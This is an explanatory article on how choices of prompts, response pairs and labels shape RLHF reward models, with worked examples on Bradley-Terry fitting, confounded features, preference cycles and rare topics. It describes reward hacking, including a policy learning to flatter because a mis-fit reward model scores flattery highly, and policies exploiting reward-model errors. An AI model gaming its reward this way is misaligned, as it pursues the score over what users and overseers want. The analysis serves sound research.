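# Choosing What Human Raters Judge, and How the Choice Shapes a Reward Model

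## How human judgments become a training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Developers use it where they can recognize good behavior but cannot write a formula for it. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it widely known. Developers first train a language model on a large part of the text on the web, which teaches it only to continue whatever text it receives. They next train it on examples of questions with good answers, to get it to answer questions, and then use RLHF to move its answers toward the ones people prefer. RLHF is now one of several training stages, as Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Newer stages train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics, while developers use RLHF for style and subtler preferences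 that are hard to quantify.

Human judgment is expensive, so the method uses little of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by having people compare video clips one or two seconds long. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A reward model, trained on those comparisons to predict what a person would prefer, supplied the reward for everything else. The system that trains against the reward model is called the policy. What a reward model can learn depends on which small fraction of the interactions people see, and a person or an algorithm has to choose that fraction.

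### One question and two answers

Lambert gives two example responses to a user who asks a chatbot, "How can I improve my sleep quality?" Response A, typical of an early model, is a plain sentence advising the user to keep a regular bedtime, avoid late caffeine, and make the bedroom quiet and dark. Response B is more elaborate, with headings, steps for tonight, daily habits, a one-line rule, and advice to see a clinician if the trouble persists.

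To turn human judgments into training data, a developer draws a prompt from a pool. A single model can then write two different responses to it, because it picks each word partly by chance. A rater reads both side by side and picks one. Developers ask for a choice because people can usually tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write a good one themselves.

The rater is often a contractor at a data vendor. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that the developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions for the task, which outsiders usually don't see. Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner, on a scale of five or eight points, but most developers reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. Another AI model can replace the rater at a much lower price, but according to Lambert, the leading labs still treat human preference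 data as a competitive advantage.

Say the rater picks B. This means only that the rater preferred B to the other response on the screen, and both could be wrong. The rater also didn't compare B with responses that nobody generated, such as one that first asks how long the bad sleep has been going on.

### From votes to scores

The next step is to fit the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, the one that would predict the next word, with one that outputs a number. To connect scores with votes they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

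P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the version above. The chance that a rater prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 88% if A scores two points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it.

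Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters until its predictions match the recorded votes as well as they can. Each comparison carries a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons. In the sleep example, where the rater preferred B, the loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores A and B equally, 0.13 if it scores B two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores B two points lower. The same parameters produce the scores for every other prompt, so a vote for B may also raise the scores of long, structured answers about back pain or tax returns. Reward models are meant to generalize this way, because nobody will vote on most responses. But this generalization also means that a lopsided set of comparisons can distort the scores of responses that no rater saw.

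Real votes are noisy. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT and the standard recipe for chatbots. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however obvious the better clip is.

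Collecting more comparisons does not necessarily help. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine responses to a prompt at once, which produces comparisons quickly, since nine responses make 36 pairs. But pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence about what people want than 36 independent comparisons would. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit (it learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern) in a single pass. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed the overfitting.

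### Training against the scores

In the last step, the policy answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. No rater takes part in this step, which Ouyang and colleagues ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels. If the reward model overrates answers with many headings, for example, the policy will learn to use more headings. With enough training, the score keeps rising while people's approval stalls or drops, a failure that researchers call over-optimization.

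Training usually restrains the policy with a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is subtracted from the reward and grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. A coefficient, β, scales the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves it less free to raise its score.

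A developer can stop there, or collect comparisons of the new policy's responses and repeat the cycle.

### Six places where someone chooses

In every round, somebody decides what raters will see and what becomes of their answers. The decisions fall at six points.

1. The pool of prompts, or sampling frame. The development team picks the source, and other people usually fill it. For InstructGPT these were mainly OpenAI's customers. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed what the developers of six model families have published about their training, and reports that Anthropic in 2022 and Meta for Llama 2 had raters write the prompts themselves. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better, a practice that *Users as Annotators* (2025) takes as its starting point; there the user's own question is the prompt.

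2. The prompts drawn from the pool. Engineers on the team set the rules and software applies them, for example by removing duplicates and personal information. Alibaba's Qwen team has described an automatic tagger that helps to select requests for diversity and complexity, though Chalkidis could not establish whether it chose the prompts for human comparison too.

3. The model and settings that write the responses. Researchers on the team choose these. The writer may be the current policy, an older version or something else entirely: *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a recipe for producing comparison data, takes its candidates from a whole pool of language models. The settings include how much chance enters the choice of each word, which affects how different the responses turn out.

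4. The pairs sent to raters. With only two responses to a prompt there is nothing left to pick. With more, the team can have raters rank them all or leave the choice to an algorithm. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent people the pairs on which those models disagreed most. The system in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for pairs that resemble the ones its reward model gets wrong or scores with low confidence.

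5. The labels kept. Raters make a first cut when they skip an unclear prompt or mark a pair as impossible to compare, and the team makes a second. Anthropic's 2022 team discarded comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference, and Meta's Llama 3 team dropped samples with similar responses, Chalkidis reports. Rules like these take the close calls out of the data. Quality takes a toll as well: in a typical contract of about $500,000, spread over six weeks, Lambert expects buyers to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

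6. The prompts that train the policy. The team decides again, and it need not reuse the prompts that raters worked on. For InstructGPT, the reward model learned from prompts by customers and by raters, while the policy trained on customers' prompts alone. The further apart the two sets are, the more the policy's training rests on scores for kinds of request that raters never judged.

The developer makes most of these decisions, even when customers, raters or an algorithm carry them out. Chalkidis found that companies had mostly been open about the form of the rating task, but had poorly documented how they selected prompts and filtered data.

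### Whose judgment, and of what

Choosing the raters is a different decision from choosing what they see. Ouyang and colleagues treated these decisions separately when they asked whom InstructGPT was aligned to. The preferences came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, who therefore largely determined what the contractors judged. The contractors could not see the setting in which a response would appear.

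A developer can change who the raters are without changing what they judge, or the reverse. If raters in ten countries see A and B from the sleep example, the data will record a wider range of people choosing between the same two answers. If the original raters also see a third answer, one that begins by asking about the user's nights, their favorite may change even though their tastes haven't. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset that involved both decisions. The researchers widened the range of raters by recruiting 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and told them to go by their own opinion, whereas many projects impose a rulebook. The raters first judged responses to prompts that the researchers had fixed in advance, and then moved on to questions of their own, which let them widen the range of questions.

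Ouyang and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the choice of raters matters. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but all of these raters had passed the same screening test, so the result may not hold for people in general. Every group also judged the same kind of material, so the experiment cannot show how different prompts or responses would have affected the scores.

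*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that the choice of responses for raters to compare can change the policy that training produces. This effect disappears only under strict assumptions, such as preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and even then only for certain training objectives.

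## Why comparisons nobody makes leave the objective open

Careless raters add noise to the data, but a developer can average out much of it by collecting more votes. Missing comparisons are a harder problem. Even with many careful raters, two very different reward models may fit all the votes equally well because they disagree only about pairs that nobody has judged. Training then produces one of the two models without any votes to decide between them.

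### Features that always occur together

Suppose raters care about only two things in a response. Accuracy adds 2 points to its score, and flattering the user subtracts 1. Every pair they see contains an accurate response that flatters and an inaccurate one that doesn't. A developer could get such data by pairing answers from a strong model that tends to flatter with answers from a weak, blunt one. The accurate response leads by 2 − 1 = 1 point, so raters choose it 73% of the time.

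The developer now fits a reward model with one weight for accuracy and one for flattery. The votes determine only the sum of the two weights, which has to be 1. The true weights, 2 for accuracy and −1 for flattery, satisfy this. So do 0 and 1, which reward only flattery, and −3 and 4, which punish accuracy. All three pairs have the same loss.

Which of them the model learns depends on the training algorithm. Ordinary gradient descent, starting with both weights at zero, raises them equally because the two features always appear together, and stops at 0.5 each. This is the smallest-norm fit, the one with the lowest sum of squared weights. Penalizing large weights, which is common, also pushes toward it. Its predictions differ from the raters' choices as follows.

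| First response vs. second response | Raters who choose the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, flattering vs. inaccurate, plain | 73% | 73% |
| Accurate, flattering vs. accurate, plain | 27% | 62% |
| Accurate, plain vs. inaccurate, plain | 88% | 62% |
| Accurate, plain vs. inaccurate, flattering | 95% | 50% |

The fitted model is perfect on the only kind of pair that raters judged, and it would score just as well on a held-out test set of the same kind. But a policy that already writes accurate, plain answers will learn to flatter when trained with this model. Flattery raises its learned score from 0.5 to 1 while lowering its true score from 2 to 1. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in reward models that relied on irrelevant features. Optimizing such a reward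 moved the policy away from the reward model's training data, toward behavior with a high predicted reward and a low true one.

A million more votes on the same kind of pair would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not narrow down the weights. Adding one other type of comparison would determine the weights. If raters also compare accurate, flattering responses with accurate, plain ones, they will choose the plain one 73% of the time, so flattery must be worth −1 and accuracy 2. But real responses differ in thousands of ways, and nobody has a list of the features that coincide in a given dataset.

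In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study features that should not matter, such as wordiness. They report theory showing that a model can keep relying on such features even with unlimited data, because the reliance comes from how the training pairs are distributed. To correct this, they add ties. They take a preferred response, change only the irrelevant feature, and add the two versions to the data as a pair, with either one equally likely to be labeled the winner. A tie corrects the model only if the model currently scores the two versions differently, so they pick the ties with the widest score gaps, which improves the model about as much as a larger number of random ties. However, someone has to name the suspect feature before a program can alter it.

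Asking raters for their reasons is another way to separate features, since a rater who writes "because it's accurate" has ruled out flattery as the explanation. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) compares methods using 200 to 2,000 preference queries. Ordinary methods improved slightly with more data and then stopped improving, which the paper attributes to extra samples reinforcing reliance on the wrong features. A method that used the stated reasons kept improving.

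Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, give an example from ethics, the trolley problem. A train driver can let the train run on toward the people on its track or divert it toward people on another. A consequentialist wants the smallest number of people to come to harm, whereas a deontologist, in this simple version, refuses to steer the train into anyone. In the common situations, either one of the tracks is empty or the current track has fewer people than the other, and both moral views recommend the same action. Any number of labels for these situations will fit both. The views come apart only when the current track has more people on it and the other track isn't empty. That combination is rare, so a developer who samples ordinary situations will almost never ask about it. (The team's own method, ReQueST, constructs such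 cases for a user to judge.)

### Preferences that no single score can represent

In the flattery example, the right comparison identifies the correct weights. But no correct scores exist if, for example, raters prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time.

This can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people. One ranks the responses A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the last C > A > B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A.

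A reward model gives A, B and C one score each, so it can't represent a cycle in which 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. The scores it learns therefore depend on which pairs the developer sends to raters. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.85 points. If raters compare only A with B and B with C, A scores 0.85 above B and 1.69 above C. The model then predicts that 84% of people prefer A to C, when in fact 70% prefer C. If raters compare only B with C and C with A, B comes first and A last. In both cases, the model fits the 70% preference in each pair that raters compared. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for each pair.

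This effect can also occur when every pair is compared, if some pairs are compared more often than others. If 45% of the sampled responses are A, 45% are B and 10% are C, A comes first again, because most of A's comparisons are against B, which it usually beats. If A is the rare one instead, B comes first.

Munos and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When a reward model fits the data as well as it can, each response's predicted average win rate against the sampled responses equals its actual average win rate. Predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. If the prediction for response A against response C is wrong and the developer samples C more often, that error counts for more in A's average, the errors no longer cancel, and the scores must change. So unless the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's preferences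 exactly, the reward model depends on which responses the developer sampled, even with infinite data.

Near-duplicate responses can have the same effect, because they change what every other response is compared with. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, art scored highest, though the simulated raters' tastes had not changed. Giving near-copies less weight in the fit largely removed the effect. The researchers built this case to show that the problem can occur, and they say it provides no evidence of how often it occurs in practice. But language models tend to produce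 similar answers when they respond repeatedly to the same prompt, so real candidate sets probably contain some near-copies.

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a pairwise preference model, which takes two responses and outputs the probability that a person prefers one to the other. This model can represent all three 70% preferences in the cycle above without contradiction. Without scores, there is no top-scoring response to train toward, so they look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For this cycle, that policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

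With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any pattern of preferences, the pairwise model does not depend on how often each pair was sampled. The researchers make this claim only for that ideal case. With finite data, the model's accuracy on a pair depends on how much data there is on similar pairs. If nobody compares C with A, a pairwise model also has to extrapolate, and it may predict that A wins. The method therefore removes the distortion caused by reducing preferences to one number, but it does not make up for missing comparisons.

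Practical evidence for Nash learning is thin. In a summarization experiment judged by another language model, PaLM 2 Large, the best variant's summaries beat those of ordinary RLHF about 60% of the time, but some variants clearly lost, and Munos and colleagues warn that a fair comparison is difficult. The theoretical case is stronger. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study the worst case when users disagree. They divide the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve by what the trained policy achieves. For Nash learning, this ratio has a bound that doesn't depend on how the developer samples the pairs. For RLHF, depending on the sampling, the ratio can grow exponentially as people's votes follow their preferences more consistently, or have no upper limit, so the sampling rule alone can determine whether any guarantee exists. These worst-case results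 are weak evidence about a typical training run.

### Responses that raters saw once or twice

A comparison can also be in the data and still settle very little if it has too few votes. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) analyzes an example with three options, where option 1 has a true reward of 1 and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Nearly all of the N comparisons in the dataset are between options 1 and 2. Each has a 1-in-N chance of being between options 1 and 3 instead, so option 3 appears in about one comparison in the whole dataset.

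Whatever N is, the probability that option 3 appears exactly once is at least 37%. When it does, the rater will usually choose option 1, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, an option that is one point worse has a 27% chance of winning. So there is at least a 10% chance that the only evidence about option 3 is a vote in its favor.

Fitting then raises option 3's score to 1, the maximum in this example, where scores lie between 0 and 1. The policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With the correct scores (1, 0, 0), it picks option 1, the good option, 58% of the time. After the lucky vote, the scores are (1, 0, 1), and it picks options 1 and 3 42% of the time each. The average reward drops from 0.58 to 0.42. A larger dataset doesn't lower the risk in this example, because option 3's share of the comparisons is 1 in N, which shrinks as the dataset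 grows. If the share stayed fixed, option 3 would collect more votes as the dataset grew, and its score would eventually approach the correct value.

The 10% risk is for a model with only three possible responses, and a language model has far more. If there were ten poor options and raters compared each of them once with the good one, the chance that at least one would win would be 96%. Policy training searches for high scores, so it tends to find the poor options that scored well by luck. Random variation in reward model training adds to the problem. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that identically trained reward models gave the same responses noticeably different scores, and that the differences were not just constant offsets, which would have been harmless.

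The usual safeguard, keeping the policy close to its starting point, does not prevent the failure. Rashidinejad and Tian prove this, in the example above or a close variant of it, for direct preference optimization (DPO) and three related methods. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it optimizes the same objective as RLHF with a KL penalty. That penalty does not depend on how many votes support a score. In the example, the starting model picks all three options equally often, so a policy can favor option 3 without moving far from it.

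They propose pessimism, which means assuming that poorly tested options are bad until the data show otherwise. Their method, POWER, judges each policy by a reward function chosen to make that policy look bad while still fitting the votes reasonably well. Lowering option 3's score contradicts only one vote and barely worsens the fit, so a policy gains nothing by choosing option 3. Lowering option 1's score would contradict many votes. In the three-option case with 1,000 comparisons, the pessimistic term needs a weight of only about 0.005 for POWER to find the best policy. More generally, they prove that the trained policy does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

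This guarantee does not extend to good options that the data cover badly. Suppose the example is reversed, so that option 3 is the good one and the starting model already favors it, but it loses its only comparison by chance. Ordinary methods then train the model away from option 3, and so does POWER, whose average reward ends up more than 0.2 below the starting model's. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore add a second mechanism, which gradually discounts the votes on rarely compared pairs so that the policy keeps its original behavior there. The combination beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction-following. When there is little evidence about an option, however, the first mechanism steers the policy away from it, while the second keeps the policy close to the starting model. The developer has to decide how much of each to use, and the votes cannot help because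 there are hardly any on the options this decision affects.

### Scores for different prompts

Raters almost always compare two responses to the same prompt, rather than, say, an answer about sleep with an answer about tax returns. Their votes therefore don't determine the baseline score for each prompt. A developer could add 5 points to every sleep answer's score and subtract 5 from every tax answer's without changing the loss or any predicted vote.

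The free baselines do no harm when scores are only used to rank responses to the same prompt. They matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to keep only the highest-scoring responses in a large training set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested reward models on this task. They used 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each reward model scored all the responses, and the researchers kept the top 30%. A random selection would have had an average rating of 2.83, and a perfect one 3.73. The selections of six open reward models averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

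So the baselines are not arbitrary in practice, even though three of the six models had trained only on pairwise preferences, which do not constrain the baselines. To confirm that the baselines helped, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed each prompt's baseline by subtracting the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the selected responses got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The selected responses also got worse when two commercial models acted as judges, by 0.10 points with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 points with Claude Haiku 5.5.

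The baselines aren't right either. On HelpSteer, differences between prompts account for about 26% of the variation in the human ratings, but for 45% to 65% of the variation in the scores of the eighteen models and judges that the researchers tested. On its successor, HelpSteer2, the average human rating barely differs between prompts, but differences between prompts still account for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six main reward models' scores. At least some of this variation between prompts must come from something other than the quality that the raters had in mind.

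Ratings on a common scale can determine a prompt's baseline, which more comparisons within prompts cannot do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on 5,239 prompts in three ways. One version learned each prompt's average rating and the differences between its responses, another learned only the differences, and a control learned averages shuffled between prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the version with correct averages selected responses that people had rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by the differences-only version, and 0.11 points higher than the control's. But it was slightly worse at ranking responses to a single prompt, with 75.3% of pairs right against 76.1% for the differences-only version. A developer who relied on the standard accuracy test would therefore have picked the worse filter. A preliminary test found no difference in the final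 model, so it is still unclear whether a better filter leads to a better one.

### What pretraining fills in

Real reward models, unlike those in the worked examples above, start from language models that have trained on vast amounts of text about accuracy, flattery and nearly everything else raters might care about. This might ease worries about coverage, because a pretrained model might tell flattery from accuracy even when the votes give it no basis for doing so, and apply what it learns to prompts unlike any that raters saw. The HelpSteer selections partly support this, because models trained only on pairs ended up with informative baselines, and that information probably came from pretraining.

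But pretraining fills the gaps with the tendencies of one particular language model, and another model's tendencies may differ. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions about values. One developer had used the same preference data to train a reward model on Llama and another on Gemma. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher.

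Christian and colleagues then trained reward models of their own on both base models, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through a run on 77,000 comparisons. Removing most of it took around 100,000 comparisons. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. These results cover one-word answers and one pair of values, so they don't show how much the choice of base model affects full-length responses. But they show that identical votes can be consistent with different values, and that the base model then influences which values the reward model ends up with.

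Agreement among reward models is weak evidence that they are right about comparisons raters never made. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed about equally well on data like their training data. On different data their scores diverged, and they diverged more between models pretrained from different random seeds than between models that shared their pretraining. Models with the same pretraining may therefore agree because they make the same mistake.

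Pretraining can help most with responses that have few votes, because a sensible starting guess limits the effect of one unlucky label. It can also separate features that coincide in the data, if the base model's tendencies happen to match what raters want. It can't resolve a cycle of preferences, because no set of scores can represent one. It also can't determine which moral view of the trolley problem a particular user holds. Text on the web argues for both views, so a pretrained model can represent either, but someone still has to ask that user about the rare case.

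## Choosing the prompts

Before collecting prompts, a developer has to decide what the list should represent, and several choices are reasonable. The list could represent all the requests the model will receive, in which case a company that sends the same template a million times counts a million times. It could instead represent users, with each counting equally, or concentrate on requests where a bad answer would do serious harm, even if they are rare.

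### How OpenAI built the InstructGPT list

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Customers wrote 26,584 of them and paid raters wrote 6,623. The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. The team used no requests from products that customers had built with the models, because consent was easier to get in the Playground, where an alert told people that OpenAI could train future models on their prompts. These prompts therefore represent people trying out a model better than they represent users of finished products.

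The team then removed duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening, which catches templates that a customer has filled in many times. It also capped each customer at about 200 prompts, less than 1% of the customers' part of the list. The average customer contributed about five. These steps make the list less representative of all requests, but they represent users more equally. Finally, the team used each customer's prompts only for training or only for testing, so that the tests would measure how the models handled customers they had not learned from.

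Requests to generate text, such as stories and advertisements, made up 45.6% of the resulting data. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, and summarization 4.2%. More than 96% of the data was in English. These shares largely reflect who used the Playground and what they wanted from it.

When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because the training set had too few prompts with false premises, though they did not test this by adding more. But the model could answer questions about code and write a French story about a time-traveling frog, although code and French were both very rare in its training data. It often replied in English to prompts in other languages, however. These examples are hand-picked and not backed by measurements, but they suggest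 that a model can sometimes cope with a kind of prompt that its training data barely covers.

### Where prompts can come from

Logs of real use contain requests in people's own words and in realistic proportions. But people only ask a model for things they think it can do. Users of GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from, wrote text for it to continue, such as a list of baby names that broke off after "3." They seldom gave it instructions, so OpenAI had few logged examples of the requests it wanted the new model to handle.

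For this reason, paid workers had to write the first prompts. They invented tasks of any kind, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and turned use cases from applications to OpenAI's waitlist into prompts. To protect the applicants, another worker had first rewritten the applications as vague descriptions. OpenAI released the resulting model for testing in early 2021, and most of the reward model's prompts then came from customers' requests to the early InstructGPT models.

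Old logs may have a similar weakness even when the model behind them followed instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 pairs of responses. Its multilingual prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had volunteered by April 2023. Raters saw little difference between the two responses more often for these prompts than for the rest of the dataset. The researchers suggest that users expected less of models then and asked for simpler things, which both good and mediocre models can do. However, the raters for this part came from a different vendor and may simply have been more hesitant.

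Workers can write prompts that no log contains, including ones that need expert knowledge, but they must be paid, and their requests may not resemble users' requests. In the examples that OpenAI used to teach InstructGPT to answer, workers' prompts were on average nearly three times as long as customers', partly because many included worked examples. Lambert reports that writing prompts is now one of the main things developers pay people for, because prompts determine which topics a model trains on.

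Fixed public lists of tasks are cheap, and anyone can inspect them, but their makers tend to choose tasks with answers that a program can grade. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from two such lists, FLAN and T0, and compared them with a GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 of OpenAI's own examples. Raters preferred the FLAN model's answers only 30% of the time and the T0 model's only 27%. Classification and question answering, which the public lists favor, made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while text generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The example answers also differed between the datasets, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

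Public lists also get reused as tests. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2* that most earlier tests of reward models took their prompts from popular tests of finished language models. If a reward model and the policy trained with it both do well on their respective tests, the shared prompts may be part of the reason. About 70% of their own test consists of unpublished prompts from WildChat, a project that logs chatbot conversations with users' consent.

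A language model can write new prompts from a few human examples, in any quantity and on any topic. Lambert warns that repeated training on a model's own output narrows the data, because rare facts and styles drop out and small mistakes build up. Lambert thinks developers can largely avoid this by mixing in human data, using several different models, and filtering out duplicates and poor examples. Even with these measures, someone has to check for kinds of requests that the models never write.

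### When the rater didn't write the prompt

When prompts come from logs, the rater didn't write them and may misunderstand what the user wanted. One of the realistic examples in the InstructGPT paper is just "start with where". OpenAI told raters to try to infer the user's intent and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Raters marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. Skipping avoids meaningless votes, but leaves the reward model with less evidence about how to treat confusing requests, such as whether to ask the user what they mean.

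Prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference can also confuse raters. NVIDIA wanted no text by ChatGPT in the dataset, so it kept the users' side of each conversation and had other models rewrite the assistant's side. Raters saw only the rewritten version. If a user had asked ChatGPT to shorten its second suggestion, the new conversation might have no second suggestion, or a completely different one.

The person who wrote a prompt knows what it means, but may be a worse judge of the answers in other ways. For example, someone who asks whether their business plan is sound may prefer the answer that praises it. For this reason, Lambert asks whether different people should write the prompts and judge the answers, and treats the question as unresolved. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, with inspiring it. Separating the roles is impractical in a live conversation, where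 the same person has to read each answer and write the next message.

### Rare topics and quotas

Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 asks what to do after eating a poisonous mushroom. A random draw of 33,000 prompts, the size of the InstructGPT list, contains 0.33 of these on average. The chance that it contains none is

(1 − 1/100,000)^33,000 ≈ 0.72

so there is about a 72% chance that raters never see the topic. Yet a service that receives 100 million prompts a day would get 1,000 of these questions daily.

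The developer can instead set a quota and reserve 300 of the 33,000 places for mushroom poisoning. The topic then takes up 0.9% of the list, about 900 times its share of traffic, and a single unlucky vote no longer decides how the reward model scores it. The quota is hard to fill, because a log of a million conversations, the size of WildChat, would contain only about ten suitable prompts. The developer would have to search a log of around 30 million or pay people to write the rest. A search will also miss questions with unusual wording.

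A statistician who has oversampled a group usually corrects for it with weights, so that the totals match the population. Each prompt's weight is its topic's share of traffic divided by its share of the list. For the mushroom prompts, that is 0.00001 / 0.0091, or about 0.0011. All 300 together then count as much as 0.33 ordinary prompts, which is the average number of mushroom prompts in the random draw. During training, each one has about 1/900 of an ordinary prompt's effect on the reward model's parameters, so the model's average loss would barely change even if it got every mushroom comparison wrong.

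Weighting by traffic makes sense if a developer wants the best average performance and considers all mistakes equally bad. Leaving the quota unweighted implies that a mistake about mushrooms matters about 900 times as much as one elsewhere, which is easy to defend when the mistake could kill someone. Even a developer who reweights can hold back the 300 prompts as a test, which would measure the reward model's accuracy on the topic to within about 6 percentage points.

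But quotas of 300 prompts each for fifty topics this rare would fill 45% of the list, while those topics make up 0.05% of the traffic. If raters favor cautious answers about poisons and overdoses, the reward model may favor caution in answers about cooking too. Quotas also help only with topics that someone thought of in advance.

HelpSteer3-Preference samples separately from four kinds of request: general (46.0% of the dataset), code (21.9%), languages other than English (19.9%), and science, technology, engineering and mathematics (12.2%). Within the code and multilingual parts, however, each language's share follows its share of ShareGPT, so languages that are rare in ShareGPT are also rare in the dataset. Indonesian has about 170 pairs, and the multilingual part's thirteen languages do not include Hindi or Arabic.

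Wang and colleagues also removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses, including harmful or illegal content and personal information, and limited the conversation before each response to 2,000 words. A reward model trained on the dataset therefore gets almost no evidence about how to answer a dangerous request or work through a long document. Developers often collect dangerous requests from people or models that deliberately try to provoke bad behavior.

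### The prompts that train the policy

The developer separately chooses the prompts for training the policy, and these largely determine which of the reward model's errors the policy learns to exploit. Suppose the reward model overrates confident answers about mushrooms. If the policy never trains on a mushroom prompt, it doesn't learn to exploit that error directly. But it also isn't taught to answer mushroom questions well, and habits it learns on other prompts can still carry over to its answers about mushrooms.

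Malik and colleagues concluded that the prompts used to train the reward model should match those used to train the language model. They trained the same language model with 17 different reward models, using prompts from a public collection called Tulu 3. All the reasonably good reward models raised the language model's average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to around 60, with little difference between them. But the results were significantly worse with a reward model trained only on data from another collection, Skywork. (They were even worse when the reward model started from a different base model.) Skywork also has different responses and labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from its prompts.

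Adding more prompts can also expose more of the reward model's errors. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million new prompts to the 1 million their ByteDance team already used for policy training. The additional prompts did not improve performance, which peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

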